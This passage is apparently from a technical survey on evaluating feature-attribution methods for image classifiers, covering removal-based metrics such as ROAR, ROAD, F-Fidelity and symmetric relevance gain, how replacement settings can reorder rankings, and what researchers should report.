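Redundancy may also partly explain why only two variants succeeded. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can probably compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for a missing object. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants removed whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR, which fits this explanation.

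Cost is a further obstacle. The 18 methods, five levels of removal, five repeats and three datasets come to about 1,350 trained networks.

### ROAD: filling in pixels from their neighbours

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the network can learn from the shape of the removed areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, and ROAR paints over it. The retrained network can still give the right answer from the position of the painted area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

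They measured this leak on CIFAR-10. A network trained only on the shapes of the holes, with no picture at all, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They describe the leak with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask (the shape of the holes) and x′ is the filled image. The left side determines the accuracy that ROAR can measure. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third is the information the mask would add to the filled image. If every hole has the same flat colour, the mask is visible in the filled image. The third term is then zero, so the left side includes all of the mask's information.

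Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to find. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise:

new value = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones have 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

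Rong and colleagues ranked eight variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation on CIFAR-10, replacing the removed pixels with either a flat colour or the new fill. The table gives the rank correlations between these rankings.

| Rankings compared | Flat colour | Filled from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
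| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a flat colour, the ranking of attribution methods depended on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. With the new fill, the two orders mostly agreed, and retraining made so little difference that ROAD leaves it out. Skipping retraining cut the time to score one attribution method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and it means the test uses the original network.

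Agreement between the two orders rose just as much without retraining, when the network could not learn to use information leaked by the masks, so reducing that leakage can't be the whole reason for the improvement. The smoother fill probably also produces images closer to those the network was trained on.

However, a fill that blends in may not remove much information. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so ROAD almost restores an isolated pixel, and an attribution that correctly picks out scattered pixels may score poorly. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the blurriness bias in ROAD too. The formula also doesn't suit most tabular data, because a feature such as an applicant's income has no neighbours from which to fill it in.

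### F-Fidelity: fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng and colleagues take a middle course between retraining from scratch and leaving the model alone. Their metric, F-Fidelity, works as follows:

1. Copy the model and train the copy a little further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of each input.
2. Take the s features that the attribution ranks highest and remove a random part of them.
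3. Measure how far the copy's accuracy falls, and average over many random draws.
4. Do the same with the remaining features, where a good attribution should produce little change.

A cap keeps the test inputs similar to those in step 1. For an input with n features, the share of the top s features that the metric removes is:

share removed = min( α, βn / s )

The user chooses α. With 1,000 features, β = 0.1, α = 0.5 and s = 400, the metric would remove 200 features without the cap. The cap limits this to 100, a quarter of s. Because the training masks are random, they contain no information about the class, and the same copy of the model can be used to test every attribution method.

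In the tests on degraded explanations described earlier, F-Fidelity did best or tied for best. Fine-tuning may explain only part of this result. R-Fidelity, which also removes random parts but uses the original model, matched F-Fidelity's overall correlation with the known order in three of the four ResNet experiments on photographs. In those three, removing fewer pixels at a time was enough without fine-tuning. On two text datasets, even ordinary removal ranked the explanations almost perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues recommend the simpler metrics for models that tolerate missing words. Users can check whether their model does by masking random parts of its inputs and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

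F-Fidelity still scores explanations of one model on another, a copy trained on inputs with parts missing. That training could make the copy rely on more features than the original does, so an attribution that is right about the original would be wrong about the copy. Zheng and colleagues' tests might not reveal this, because they compare noisier and less noisy versions of the same explanation.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the mismatch by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa on masked words and then explaining that same model. Performance didn't drop on any of 16 datasets. This is a good solution for a company that hasn't yet deployed its model, but it doesn't help an auditor examining a model already in use.

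### How far the ranking moves

Without a remedy, changing how features are replaced and the order in which they are removed can reverse a ranking of attribution methods. Blücher and colleagues give this example, with the best method first.

| Replacement | Most influential removed first | Least influential removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels from a random training image | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients |
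| Pixels painted in by a generative model | LRP, Saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, Saliency |

They then tried 40 setups on 100 ImageNet photographs, combining five replacements, four patch sizes and two networks. Removing the most influential patches first gave 17 different rankings of the same methods, and removing the least influential first gave 23.

Their explanation starts from how well the network still recognises the original class when patches go at random. Call this average R, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a harsh replacement makes R equal to 0.2, even random removal quickly ruins the prediction. A perfect attribution can then beat random by at most 0.2 when the most influential patches go first, but by up to 0.8 when the least influential go first. With a gentle replacement, the first test has more room to separate the methods. Blücher and colleagues therefore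 combine the two in a measure called symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = area with least influential first − area with most influential first

R cancels out, and a random attribution scores about zero. The 40 setups now give just seven different rankings, which differ only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods.

This is a large improvement, but SRG doesn't remove the dependence on the baseline value. The three-feature model s = 2a + 1b − 0.5c, with input (0.5, 4, 1), shows why. These are the SRG scores, using the same area formula as Pixel-Flipping:

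| Baseline for b | Gradient | Gradient x Input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

When the baseline for b is 4, replacing b changes nothing, so ranking it first is a mistake. This mistake shows up in both removal orders, so it is still visible when they are combined. Picard and colleagues also found that SRG rankings still changed when they tested more attribution methods and more replacements.

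A test on ImageNet compared 11 ways of replacing removed features, using two common metrics, Deletion and Insertion. Deletion gave very different rankings depending on the replacement. Insertion, which starts from an image made only of replacement values, gave much steadier rankings. But 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from the training data. Insertion therefore probably measures mainly how quickly an attribution makes the image resemble the training data again, so its stability isn't a reason to trust it.

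Some differences between methods do not depend on the settings. In Blücher and colleagues' final comparison, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when they used the same replacement as the test and 0.40 with the least favourable one, both higher than LRP (0.35) and Gradient x Input (0.05).

### Realistic replacements

The pixels that replace a removed feature should remove its information and still leave a plausible image. Picard and colleagues found that no existing replacement did both, and that replacements that removed more information generally produced stranger images. They instead generate an image that sets the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and take replacement pixels from it. This gave a better compromise, but each model needs its own image, and the search for that image may not find the best one.

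Generative models can instead fill the removed regions with plausible content. Blücher and colleagues found that networks kept recognising the original class for longest when a diffusion model did the filling. The results closely matched those from a vision transformer that left the patches out, as some vision transformers can. That is a good sign, because leaving a patch out adds no artificial pixels.

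A believable replacement takes more computation, and it can also put back the feature it was meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and a faithful attribution highlights the snow. Picard and colleagues point out that when the snow is removed, the generative model will fill the gap with more snow, so the prediction won't change and the attribution will get a bad score. If an unfaithful attribution highlights the dog instead, the generative model may replace the dog with even more snow.

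*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reduces this risk by directing the generative model to repaint the most relevant pixels so they match the class the network ranks second. The metric then checks whether the prediction switches. This approach separated real attribution methods from random ones, which deleting, blurring or averaging pixels often failed to do. But it tests whether the highlighted area can hold evidence for another class, which isn't quite the same as whether it held the evidence for the first. It may also favour large connected areas, where there is room to paint a different object.

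Simple replacements remain common. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred replacements, which is better than using one but can hide the fact that a method wins on only one of them. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets image patches to zero and reports scores for both removal orders and the difference between them. On ImageNet, its new method BiCAM beats an older one, AGCAM, when the least important patches are removed first (0.548 against 0.530, where higher is better). It loses narrowly when the most important are removed first (0.165 against 0.161, where lower is better). The difference favours BiCAM, but because the paper reports all three numbers, readers can see that the order matters.

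### Choosing settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would make a chosen method win. Their 18 combinations used only settings common in the literature: three patch sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and attributions with or without rescaling. On handwritten digits, changing the replacement from noise to blurring moved LRP from last place to first.

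These are the faithfulness scores on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays. Lower is better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (usual settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each method can come first. The gaps between Saliency and Kernel SHAP are small and could be noise, since the paper gives no margins of error, but LRP's move from first to a distant last is harder to dismiss. The manipulation failed to change the top method on ImageNet, where Saliency stayed first in every comparison the paper prints, although its lead over Kernel SHAP shrank from 3.8 points to 0.45.

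The same study shows why researchers should not copy a rival method's score from another paper. Changing the settings lowered LRP's score on handwritten digits from 25.20 to 7.86 without changing the explanations. Comparing a new method under the second settings with LRP under the first would show a large improvement that might not exist.

As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks:

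mean resilience rank = average over settings of ( rank / number of methods )

The best method in each setting has rank 0. A method can no longer come out best because of one favorable setting, but researchers can still influence the result by deciding which settings are acceptable. Each added setting requires more computation, and the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest a public database of results, built with tools such as Quantus and OpenXAI. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues present Meta-Rank, an open platform for images that tests eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets.

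An average rank isn't enough without the underlying scores. Saliency has the worst mean resilience rank on ImageNet (0.41, compared with 0.26 for LRP), yet it scores best in all four ImageNet settings shown in the paper. Either Saliency ranks much lower in the other 14 settings or the calculation contains a mistake, and the published tables don't show which.

### What the toolkits include and what to report

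Quantus includes ROAD, in an implementation that Rong and colleagues call official, but it does not include ROAR or F-Fidelity. A user could fine-tune a copy of the model on masked inputs and pass it to Quantus, as long as they report that the scores come from the copy.

OpenXAI includes none of the three remedies. PGI and PGU add only small amounts of noise, so most altered applicants stay close to real ones, but PGI's ranking can still change with the type of noise.

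Anyone who publishes a removal score should state what replaced the removed features, the patch size, the share of features removed, the order of removal, and whether the test used the original model. Blücher and colleagues found that the replacement and the number of patches were more closely related to the ranking than the choice of network, so those are the first settings to vary. Researchers should also report rankings separately for both removal orders and at least two kinds of replacement, not only as an average.

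The random control that the Quantus developers recommend is especially useful here. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) used one to show that isolated holes in the input lower the output beyond the effect of the information they remove. If random removal lowers the output almost as fast as removal by importance, a less disruptive replacement is worth trying before comparing the methods. Researchers who didn't fix their settings in advance should publish the results for every setting they tried.
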